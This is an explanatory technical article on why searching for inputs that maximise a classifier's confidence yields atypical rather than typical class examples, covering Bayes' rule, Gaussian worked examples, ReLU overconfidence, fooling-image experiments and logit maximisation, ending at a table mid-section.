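# Generating Typical Examples of a Class from a Classifier's Confidence: Posterior versus Likelihood

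## What do a classifier's confidence and a class's likelihood measure?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "tabby cat". People can also use it in reverse, by choosing a class and searching for the input that the classifier gives the highest probability of belonging to it. A search for "goldfish" usually doesn't end at a typical goldfish, partly for a reason that would remain even if the classifier were perfect.

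Write x for the input and c for the class. The posterior p(c|x), which practitioners also call the classifier's confidence, is the probability of the class given the input: of all the things that look exactly like this, what share are goldfish? The likelihood p(x|c) answers the opposite question: of all goldfish pictures, what share look exactly like this? (For photographs the likelihood is strictly a density, since any exact grid of pixels has a probability of practically zero. Comparing two pictures works the same way.)

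### Models of the class and models of the input

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. For each input the network computes one real number per class, the logit or class score, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum:

p(c|x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Here f_c(x) is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all classes k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 become the same probabilities, because the extra 10 multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. An ordinary classifier's training objective doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use this freedom to train a network so that the level tracks how common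 the input is.

Softmax outputs can be read as posteriors because training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which for each labelled example is minus the log of the probability the network gives the correct class. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs that a network minimising cross-entropy or squared error produces outputs that estimate p(c|x). They wrote partly to correct colleagues who treated the outputs as likelihoods. The proofs apply at the minimum of the loss, and a real network gets near it only with enough data, enough capacity and training classes in the right proportions.

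So an actual network's confidence is an estimate, and often a poor one. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 ways to measure calibration and cites many studies that found overconfidence, as well as one that found recent models to be among the best calibrated. Calibration is an average over a dataset, so a well-calibrated classifier can still be badly wrong about inputs the dataset doesn't contain, such as images that nobody would ever photograph.

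A network that estimates p(c|x) directly is a discriminative model. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Bishop and Lasserre, 2007) contrasts this with a generative model, which represents the joint distribution p(x, c), typically as the frequency of each class times the likelihood of inputs within it. A generative model can produce new inputs by picking a class and then drawing x from p(x|c). A discriminative model has no distribution over inputs to draw from, so generating examples from it requires a search for inputs that it classifies with high confidence.

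A generative model can also classify an image by computing the image's likelihood under every class, weighting each likelihood by the class's frequency, and picking the class with the largest result. In practice discriminative classifiers dominate, because describing whole images is much harder than telling their classes apart. The textbook comparison is between naive Bayes, a generative method that treats features as independent within each class, and logistic regression, a discriminative method that fits a linear formula to the log odds between classes. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) recounts Ng and Jordan's result that generative classifiers approach their final error rate with less data but end up with a higher error than discriminative ones.

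The same tension appears on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) trained a series of generative classifiers on it, varying a setting that shifts the emphasis from modelling images to separating classes. Accuracy rose from 67.3% with the most emphasis on modelling images to 76.3% with the most on separating classes, compared with 77.4% for a standard discriminative network. Though less accurate, the generative models can distinguish an image that fits two classes well from one that fits neither. Posteriors can't, because they always add up to one across the classes, so either image could get an even split between the two. Both likelihoods would be high for the first image and low for the second.

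### Bayes' rule, and the term that classification can ignore

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / p(x)

The prior p(c) is how common the class is. The marginal density p(x) is how common the input is over all classes together, that is, the sum of p(x|k) p(k) over every class k. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

log p(c|x) = log p(x|c) + log p(c) − log p(x)

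Log confidence is therefore log likelihood plus two corrections. The correction for the prior, log p(c), matters when comparing classes. A network's posteriors reflect the class frequencies of its training data, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes, unless the training objective reweights the classes. But the prior doesn't affect a search for the best example of one class, because c is fixed and log p(c) is constant.

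The last term, by contrast, varies with the input. Richard and Lippmann mention that conventional classifiers usually leave p(x) out because it is common to all classes. That is fine when choosing a class for a fixed x. But when the class is fixed and the search is over inputs, p(x) changes at every step. It enters with a minus sign, so if two inputs have the same likelihood within the class, the one that is rarer overall has the higher confidence.

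The term −log p(x) is larger for rarer inputs, but rarity alone doesn't raise confidence. If an input became ten times rarer in every class, including the target class, its log likelihood would fall by log 10 and −log p(x) would rise by log 10, so confidence would stay the same. Rarity raises confidence only when the input becomes rarer in the other classes by a larger factor than in the target class. Likelihood has no offsetting term, so it falls whenever the input becomes rarer in the target class.

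### A worked example

Suppose two species, A and B, are equally common, and every animal has exactly one of three markings.

| Marking | Share of A | Share of B | Share of all animals | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Spots | 0.39 | 0.7999 | 0.59495 | 0.33 |
| Crest | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00505 | 0.99 |

The confidence for stripes is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, and the other rows are calculated the same way. These are the true posteriors, not a network's estimates. A crest gives the highest confidence in A, 0.99, but only one A in a hundred has a crest.

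In natural logarithms, confidence in A given a crest is −4.605 (likelihood) − 0.693 (prior) + 5.288 (rarity) = −0.010. Given stripes, it is −0.511 − 0.693 + 0.916 = −0.288. The crest's likelihood term is about 4.09 lower than that of stripes, but its rarity term is about 4.37 higher, so the crest gives higher confidence. Confidence can stay this high however small the likelihood is. If one A in a million had a crest and one B in a hundred million, confidence in A would still be 0.99.

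The likelihoods in the column for A add up to one because they divide the members of A among the three markings. The confidences add up to about 2.07. Their sum isn't fixed, because softmax makes the probabilities sum to one across the classes for each input, not across inputs. The basic mistake in expecting a high-confidence example to be common is treating confidence as a distribution over inputs.

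Changing the priors doesn't help here. If only one animal in ten were an A, the three confidences would drop to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.92, in the same order as before. (With two classes the order never depends on the priors. With three or more it can, because the priors set how heavily each rival counts.)

Street photographs show the same pattern. In *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?*, Doersch, Singh and colleagues looked for the visual elements that characterise a city, using roughly 10,000 Google Street View images for each of twelve cities. Sidewalks and cars are common in Paris but hardly distinguish it from other cities, while the Eiffel Tower does distinguish it but accounts for less than 0.0001% of their data. They decided that neither frequency nor distinctiveness was enough, and built a procedure that keeps image patches which recur within the city and seldom match anything outside it.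 For Paris it returned doors, balconies, windows with railings, street signs and lampposts. They chose to look between the two extremes, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which point between them to choose.

### Three things "typical" can mean

A "typical" A could mean the most probable member of A, which is the input x with the highest p(x|A). In the table, that input is a striped animal.

A request for a typical example could also mean a random draw from the class, which has no single right answer. Six draws in ten from class A are striped, about four in ten are spotted, and one in a hundred is crested. A spotted A is ordinary, yet the classifier, going by the marking alone, would label it B. With images, a random draw and the most probable member can differ much more than in the three-row table, because in high dimensions nearly all draws may come from a region (the typical set) far from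 the density's peak.

The request could also be for the member that best distinguishes the class, the one a field guide would show so that readers don't confuse A with B. This is the crested animal, the only one of the three that maximising confidence will find.

The most probable member of A and the most distinguishing one can be the same, but they don't have to be. They would be the same if the most common marking in A were also the one that B most conspicuously lacked, and random draws from A would then mostly agree with both.

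Published work on typicality switches between these meanings. Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, relate the typicality of an image to p(x|c) and estimate it with a separate model fitted only to typical images of the class. They then offer a second measure computed from the classifier's own softmax output, which is a posterior. The two measures would rank the inputs in the table above differently. Saleh et al. also warn against confusing atypical members of a class with members near the boundary with another class. An atypical object can lie far from every other class, and a classifier may then have no trouble classifying it.

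Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, define typicality with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. They add noise to an image and measure how much better the model removes it when it has the class label than when it has none. Denoising error serves as a rough stand-in for negative log likelihood, so the improvement is roughly log p(x|c) − log p(x). By the identity above, that equals log p(c|x) − log p(c). With the class held fixed, their "typicality" should then rank inputs approximately as a good classifier's confidence would, which makes it a measure of what distinguishes a class rather than of what is common in it. Their results fit this reading. For portraits from the 1920s the method picked out aviator goggles, which can hardly have been on most of the faces.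 The portrait patches they ranked all came from real photographs, so nothing stranger than the dataset itself could come out on top. (In a further experiment they also ranked patches of street views that the model had translated from one country to another.)

Everyday usage doesn't give "typical" a single meaning either, whichever meaning experiments on human judgement favour. *Paris Beyond Frommer's*, a commentary on the work of Doersch and colleagues, opens by asking the reader to picture Paris. Its author sees the Eiffel Tower, Notre Dame and the bridges over the Seine, but immediately concedes that most of Paris looks nothing like that.

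### Why generate examples of a class at all

The most obvious reason to generate examples of a class is to use the examples themselves, for instance as pictures of goldfish to look at or as synthetic images to enlarge a training set. A varied set of random samples from the class would work for either purpose, but a picture that no one would recognize as a goldfish is useless, however confident the classifier is.

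Other people want to see what the network has learned to associate with the goldfish class. An input that raises the network's confidence in that class is evidence of this, whether or not it resembles anything real.

A narrower version of the same interest is to catch a classifier relying on cues that have nothing to do with the class. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe how this reliance arises. If most training images of waterbirds have water behind them, a discriminative network can fit those images confidently from the background. The cost on them then flattens out, and little pressure remains to learn anything about the bird. On Waterbirds, a benchmark built around that correlation, a standard classifier scored 88.8% on data like its training data and 32.2% on the worst-served group of images. A generative classifier scored 96.8%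 and 79.4%. (This isn't a general immunity: Mackowiak and colleagues found that their generative models coped no better than the discriminative one with corrupted ImageNet photographs.)

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a generative model must account for the entire image, both the bird and the water. This makes it hard to expose a classifier's shortcut by generating likely examples. A faithful sample of a waterbird will usually have water behind it because real photographs do, whether or not the classifier uses the water. A search for what the classifier depends on must therefore use the classifier's own confidence.

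## Why is a classifier most confident about atypical inputs?

In the earlier example, the classifier was most confident about crested animals, although only one A in a hundred has a crest. That search had only three markings to choose from, so it could go no further than a crest. Images vary almost continuously, so a search over them can keep moving away from ordinary members of the class as long as confidence keeps rising. How far it moves depends partly on the true distributions of the classes and partly on how a trained network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

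### A perfect classifier and two bell curves

Let each input be a single number x. Members of class A follow N(1, 1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Members of class B follow N(−1, 1), and the classes are equally common. When one density is divided by the other, the x² terms cancel. The log odds of A against B are then 2x, which gives

p(A|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

This function has no maximum. Confidence is 0.88 at the mean of A, 0.9975 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 5, where the likelihood p(x|A) has dropped to 0.0003 of its peak. An input at x = 5 is very unusual for class A, but the classifier's high confidence is correct. About one A in 32,000 lies beyond that point, compared with only about one B in a billion, so an input from there is almost certainly an A.

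A different rival changes the result. Suppose B follows N(0, 4) instead, with its mean at 0 and twice the spread.

| x | Likelihood under A, relative to its peak | Confidence in A, rival N(−1, 1) | Confidence in A, rival N(0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 4/3 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.9975 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.99995 | 0.015 |

Far from both means, the wider class, B, always has the higher density, so confidence in A now peaks at x = 4/3 and then falls. A search for A therefore ends close to A's mean, at a good example. A search for B moves away from typical examples, because confidence in B approaches 1 far out in both directions without ever reaching a peak. At B's own mean it is only 0.45, so the classifier would label B's most likely member an A. The outcome therefore depends on the tails of the distributions, where a training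 set has the fewest examples.

A class can also have other classes on both sides, which can keep confidence highest near its mean. With three equally common classes of variance 1, centred at −2, 0 and 2, confidence in the middle class peaks at its mean, 0. This effect mostly disappears in high dimensions. On a line, only two classes can be outermost, but if 1,000 class means lie in general position in a space of at least 999 dimensions, each mean is a corner of the shape they span, so some direction from it leads away from all the other means. If the classes have equal spread, confidence in that class rises towards 1 along that direction.

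Mackowiak and colleagues saw this in one of their generative classifiers. The network maps each image to a point in a space where every class is a Gaussian cloud, and confidence depends on the differences between the squared distances to the class centres. They altered images until the classifier assigned them to a chosen class with a required margin of confidence. The region of highest confidence wasn't the one nearest the target's centre, and images that met a large margin ended up far outside the original distribution. Since this classifier is generative, discriminative training can't be the whole explanation. (Having the likelihoods did help in another way. When the attack pushed for unlimited confidence, the model could flag the resulting images as abnormal almost every time.)

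### A feature on which the classes don't differ

With two or more features, raising confidence can also distort a feature that has the same distribution in both classes.

Imagine two equally common bird species. Species A has longer wings on average, and leg length has the same average and spread in both. Within each species big birds have both longer wings and longer legs, with a correlation of 0.8. Measure both features in standard deviations, put the mean of A at (0.5, 0) and the mean of B at (−0.5, 0), and assume Gaussian distributions. The covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread of each feature and how they vary together, has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. For Gaussian classes that share Σ, confidence rises fastest along

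Σ⁻¹(μA − μB)

where μA and μB are the class means. Here the difference between the means is (1, 0), and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns it into a multiple of (1, −0.8). The log odds of A are 2.78 times wing length minus 2.22 times leg length.

The classifier gives an average A a confidence of 0.80. If the bird's legs are one standard deviation shorter and its wings are unchanged, confidence rises to 0.97, while its likelihood drops to a quarter of the peak. Long wings can mean either that the bird is an A or that it is simply big. Short legs make the second explanation less likely, so they raise confidence even though leg length alone carries no information about the species.

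Real A's with wings one standard deviation longer than average have legs 0.8 standard deviations longer on average. Gradient ascent on confidence, starting from an average A, instead shortens the legs by 0.8 standard deviations as it lengthens the wings by one. This produces an atypical bird, with the long wings of a large A and the short legs of a small one.

The same difference comes up in research on language models. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept from the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes at some layer. Probes are often fitted by logistic regression. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes that for Gaussian classes with a shared Σ, the coefficients with unlimited data are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. For the birds, this gives the direction (1, −0.8), while the mean difference itself is (1,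 0), which lengthens the wings and leaves the legs unchanged.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a covariance-adjusted direction, the mean difference and a graded series between them in three language models. They scored each direction on how well it detected truthfulness or positive sentiment, and on how strongly adding it to the hidden state changed the model's behaviour (steering). They held the effect on neutral text fixed so that no direction could score well just by disturbing the model more. For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. The two best directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But the pure mean difference wasn't always best for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had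 a 27–56% stronger effect, although the gain shrank or vanished when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

Steering strength isn't typicality, so this is a parallel to the birds rather than a test of them. The gap between the two directions can also be small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression directions with mean differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. For compassion it was 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in another. For honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower figure in the model where honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate. (In the bird example it is 0.78.)

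### Trained networks far from their data

The confidences in the Gaussian examples were true posteriors, but a trained network only estimates the posterior. Two networks that agree on every training photograph can still put an image of television static in different classes. Each network outputs a confidence for the static even if no class ever produces such an image, in which case Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the true posterior is undefined.

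For one common family of networks, confidence far from the training data can be worked out mathematically. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks whose only non-linear operations are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

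Multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate with α. The logit with the highest rate keeps increasing its lead over the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if the leading logit gains 0.5 on its only rival for each unit of α, and the constants are zero, confidence is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

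This is the same arithmetic as in the first Gaussian example, where the log odds were 2x and the straight line was correct at every distance. A network extrapolates the line from the last region the ray reaches. That region may contain no training data, and the class that ends up with all the confidence may have nothing to do with the input.

The theorem requires that, in each region, no two classes have logits that change in exactly the same way with the input. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. "Almost any" input excludes the directions in which two classes' logits tie exactly for the fastest growth. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard fix for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger.

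The theorem also requires unbounded inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on four sets of small images (handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of photographs). They multiplied noise images by growing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other three sets. They then brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. For all four sets, the confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

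Strange images don't always get high confidence, but a search easily finds ones that do. The networks' average top confidence on unscaled, smoothed noise was between 0.46 and 0.83. When Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confident version, the average rose to 1.000 on all four datasets, and the resulting images looked nothing like digits or photographs.

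In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, so all the logits shrink to zero far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence then spreads evenly over the classes. They also retrained ordinary networks to give all classes equal confidence around noise images. This lowered the average top confidence on the optimised noise to 0.16 or less and left the test error about the same. Scaling up an input could still make these networks nearly certain, though it usually took a larger factor.

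Another approach is to average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that doing this for the last layer alone limits confidence far from the training data. However, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that such networks can still be overconfident, though less so than networks with a single setting of the weights.

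Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input. This breaks the scaling argument, at least in theory. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that gradient descent has trained to convergence on squared error, which isn't how people train image classifiers. Bounded logits can also still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 7 between the logits gives a probability of 0.999.

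Confidence becomes unreliable even on inputs far less odd than scaled-up noise. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) call an input atypical if its likelihood is low under every class, and estimate this by fitting a Gaussian to each class in a network's last hidden layer. Among ordinary test inputs with similar confidence, the network was wrong more often about the atypical ones. They also prove a version of this for logistic regression on Gaussian data, where overconfidence grows with the input's distance from the centre and is worse with smaller training sets. A fitted classifier is therefore more confident about unusual inputs than a perfect classifier would be. This overconfidence adds to the effect in the previous examples, and both lead a search for maximum confidence towards unusual inputs.

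### Fooling images

Well before the theorem, people had found unrecognisable images that classifiers label with high confidence. The best-known experiment is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). It used LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and was by then a standard model.

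Their main search method was an evolutionary algorithm that stored, for each class, the image that had received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picked a stored image at random and made random changes to it. The altered image then replaced the stored image of any class for which it received higher confidence. They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as noise and mutated independently. In the indirect encoding, a small formula-like network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

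LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% by 200 generations with either encoding, even though the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in the directly encoded images was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. Its median confidence in the patterned images reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations. On real validation photographs, its median confidence was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. AlexNet could therefore be about as confident in an unrecognisable pattern as in a real photograph of the class.

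Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures, but got unrecognisable ones. Their hope was reasonable, because visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used the same pattern encoding to breed pictures that people and AlexNet could often both recognise, just by choosing the ones they liked. Since the encoding could produce recognisable images, the difference came from selecting for the classifier's confidence instead of human taste.

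Many of the patterns did contain some features of their class. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart, not everything its members usually have. It often repeated those features many times. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had added evidence, much as the short legs did for the bird.

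Some of these features belong to the classes rather than to the peculiarities of one network. When the experimenters took images evolved on one AlexNet and gave them to a second copy trained from a different random start, the second copy gave about 64% of them the same label. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a quite different design, only around 20% got the same label. Even so, images evolved against the average of three networks with different designs reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The high confidence seems to come both from real distinguishing features that many networks share and from errors that only one network makes.

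The patterned images got the lowest confidence for dogs and cats, which have far more ImageNet classes than, say, cars. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations but didn't test which is right. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Or it may be hard to find a pattern that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel without also scoring highly as a Blenheim spaniel, and softmax gives high confidence only to an image that fits one and not the other. The second explanation follows from Bayes' rule, because a close rival lowers confidence wherever it has a similar likelihood.

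They also tried to fix the problem by retraining. They put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network on the larger dataset and evolved new images against it. With LeNet they repeated this 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. Evolution still found new ones, with a median confidence of 99.15% in the last round. Retraining worked much better for AlexNet, where the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. But the new AlexNet had partly learned to recognise the style of the fooling images. It put 45 of 70 pictures from Picbreeder into the fooling class, although people had bred these pictures to be recognisable.

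In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the confidence with respect to the pixels. It also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images. Penalties on extreme pixels and on fine detail made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence. (Maximising the logit instead of the softmax output is another possible remedy, with problems of its own.)

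### Do newer networks still show the effect?

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary tests on AlexNet and extended them to two later designs: ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also introduced a simpler search that starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

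| Network | Patterned images, original budget | Independent pixels, original budget | Independent pixels, 50,000 tries per class | One pixel at a time, 50,000 tries per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures at the original budgets are close to those from 2014. AlexNet's low confidence in noise-like images came from a search that stopped after about 8,000 tries per class. With roughly six times as many tries, its median confidence was almost 100%. The one-pixel search altered less than 4% of the pixels, so its images are mostly black, with scattered coloured dots.

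ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with noise. Its median confidence passed 95% after about 13,700 one-pixel tries. This transformer has layer normalisation throughout, so the result fits the earlier point that a bound on the logits doesn't prevent high confidence. The older networks showed some resistance that the medians don't reflect. AlexNet's mean confidence in the one-pixel search was only 75%, well below its median of 97%.

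Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining, with mixed results. ResNet-50's median confidence on images of independently evolved pixels dropped from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the one-pixel search, which now had three times as many tries, still got above 97% on all three networks. For patterned images on AlexNet, the median after retraining was 84%, far above the 11.7% that Nguyen and colleagues had reported. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. Retraining the final layer can't teach a network to compute new features, so the later result is weak evidence of how well full retraining would work.

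Gupta and colleagues describe ViT-B/16 as arguably the state of the art, which overstated its standing in 2025. The three designs they tested date from 2012 to 2020. Their results make it unlikely that the effect was limited to early convolutional networks, but they didn't test the large vision models released in 2025 or 2026, and it is still unclear how easily those can be fooled in this way. All three networks also had ordinary training, whereas classifiers trained to withstand small adversarial changes give more recognisable images under the same kind of search.

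### Prompts that maximise a completion

The same search works on text. A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). We can choose a completion, such as "Paris", and search for the prompt that makes the model most likely to produce it. The completion corresponds to the class c, and the prompt to the input x.

A longer completion adds little computation. The experimenter appends it to the candidate prompt, runs the model once on the whole string and multiplies the probabilities of the completion's tokens, each given everything before it. The gradient then shows how to change the prompt to increase this product. Tokens are discrete, so the prompt can't change by tiny amounts. A common method is to adjust the tokens' vectors instead, then look for real tokens whose vectors are close to the adjusted ones.

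Nothing in this objective rewards a prompt that somebody might write, and such searches often end in strings of unrelated tokens. A prompt that repeats the word "Paris" forty times could also do very well, because another "Paris" is then the obvious continuation. By Bayes' rule, the prompts that typically come before a completion are those with a high value of

log p(completion | prompt) + log p(prompt)

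and the search uses only the first term. To take made-up numbers, suppose that a natural sentence gives the completion a probability of 0.60 and a meaningless string gives it 0.99. The string gains 0.5 in the first term. If it is also e^60 times less likely as a piece of text, it loses 60 in the second.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also provide the missing term, which is the probability of the prompt itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure how atypical a prompt is by the negative log of this probability.

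### When confidence and typicality agree

In the first Gaussian example, a search that starts between the two classes at x = 0 raises both the likelihood under A and the classifier's confidence until it reaches the mean of A at x = 1. Confidence has to rise because each step also lowers the likelihood under B. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) derives a similar condition for a single feature, and argues that the goals of high likelihood and high confidence usually agree when the classes are well separated. They agree only on the direction of a step, and only until the search passes the typical members of the class. Stopping early would therefore often give a better example than maximizing confidence, but the confidence doesn't indicate when to stop.

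Agreement is also much better when the candidates are real inputs that nobody has optimised. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on the validation photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% on the ones it misclassified. As with the portraits from the 1920s, using only real photographs limits how strange the highest-confidence input can be.

Inputs unlike the training data are riskier, even when nobody has chosen them to fool the network. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on a mixture of digits and 31,460 handwritten characters from other alphabets, after removing some that looked like digits. The network gave 5,644 images a confidence of exactly 1, to the precision of the computer. Of these, 343 were foreign characters, which no confidence threshold could have removed. Only about 1% of the foreign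 characters reached this level, compared with roughly half of the digits, so confidence was still a fairly good sign that an image was a digit.

Searching for the image with the highest confidence reliably produces a typical example only if strange images are guaranteed not to get full confidence. Suppose one strange image in a hundred does. A person picking at random from a folder of mostly ordinary digits will rarely see one. But an optimiser can reach any arrangement of pixels, and far more of those are strange than ordinary, so it can reach an enormous number of strange images with full confidence.

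## Does maximising the raw class score avoid the problem?

Softmax confidence rises whenever the target class's logit increases relative to the others, so an obvious remedy is to leave out the softmax and maximise that logit alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this for ImageNet classes in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

### Climbing the class score

Their network had a design similar to AlexNet's. To produce a picture of class c, they kept the trained weights fixed and looked for the image x that maximises

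f_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. They started from an image made entirely of zeros. The network's training images were centred on zero, so this starting point corresponds to the average photograph. Backpropagation, which normally computes how to change the weights, here gave the slope of the objective with respect to each pixel, and following it uphill led to a local maximum. Finally they added the mean training image to the result. The pictures combined several aspects of a class's appearance in a single image.

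Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a search can also raise the softmax probability by lowering the other classes' logits, without making the image more like the target class. They tried maximising the probability too, but the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of this reasoning.

### What the logit search drops

The logarithm of the softmax is

log p(c|x) = f_c(x) − log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

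and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇f_c(x) − Σ_k p(k|x) ∇f_k(x)

The last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. A search on the logit drops this term. The target class is itself part of the average, so the gradient can also be written as

∇ log p(c|x) = Σ_{k≠c} p(k|x) [∇f_c(x) − ∇f_k(x)]

Each term compares the target with one rival, and more probable rivals get more weight. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, let the first class be the target. Raising the target's logit increases log confidence at a rate of 0.335, which is one minus the target's probability. Lowering the rivals' logits increases it at rates of 0.245 and 0.090, which are the rivals' probabilities. If the search maximises the target's logit instead, the rivals' logits have no effect on the objective.

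The second form also shows that the confidence gradient shrinks as confidence rises. At 99% confidence the rivals' probabilities add up to only 0.01, so even a weak penalty can stop the search. For example, a classifier for the earlier two bell curves, centred at 1 and −1, can have logits x for A and −x for B. With λ = 0.05, the logit search stops at x = 10, far beyond any ordinary A, while the search on log confidence stops at about x = 1.3.

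Stopping this early could leave an image faint. Simonyan and colleagues' poor results with the probability might therefore come partly from weak gradients rather than from the search lowering the rivals' logits. They maximised the probability, not its logarithm, so their gradient includes the factor p(c|x). With 1,000 classes, that factor is probably also tiny at the start.

### Identical probabilities, different logits

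The case for maximising the logit depends on a high value meaning that the image is a good example of the class in its own right. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Adding any function h(x) of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged for every image, because h(x) cancels in the softmax, like the extra 10 that turned logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 12, 11 and 10. But it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇h(x). *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses this argument to show that logit gradients can be almost anything without affecting the classifier's predictions.

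For the logit to measure absolute plausibility, it would have to equal log p(x, c) up to a constant. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x, c) = log p(c|x) + log p(x)

Training fits the network to the first term on the right, log p(c|x). A perfectly trained classifier's logit is this term plus some function of the image, and nothing in the loss makes that function equal log p(x).

The table shows three classifiers for the same two bell curves. In each, the logits differ by 2x, so all three give the same correct probabilities.

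| Logit for A | Logit for B | Peak for A | Peak for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(x − 1)²/2 | −(x + 1)²/2 | x = 1 | x = −1 |
| x | −x | none | none |
| x − (x − 6)²/2 | −x − (x − 6)²/2 | x = 7 | x = 5 |

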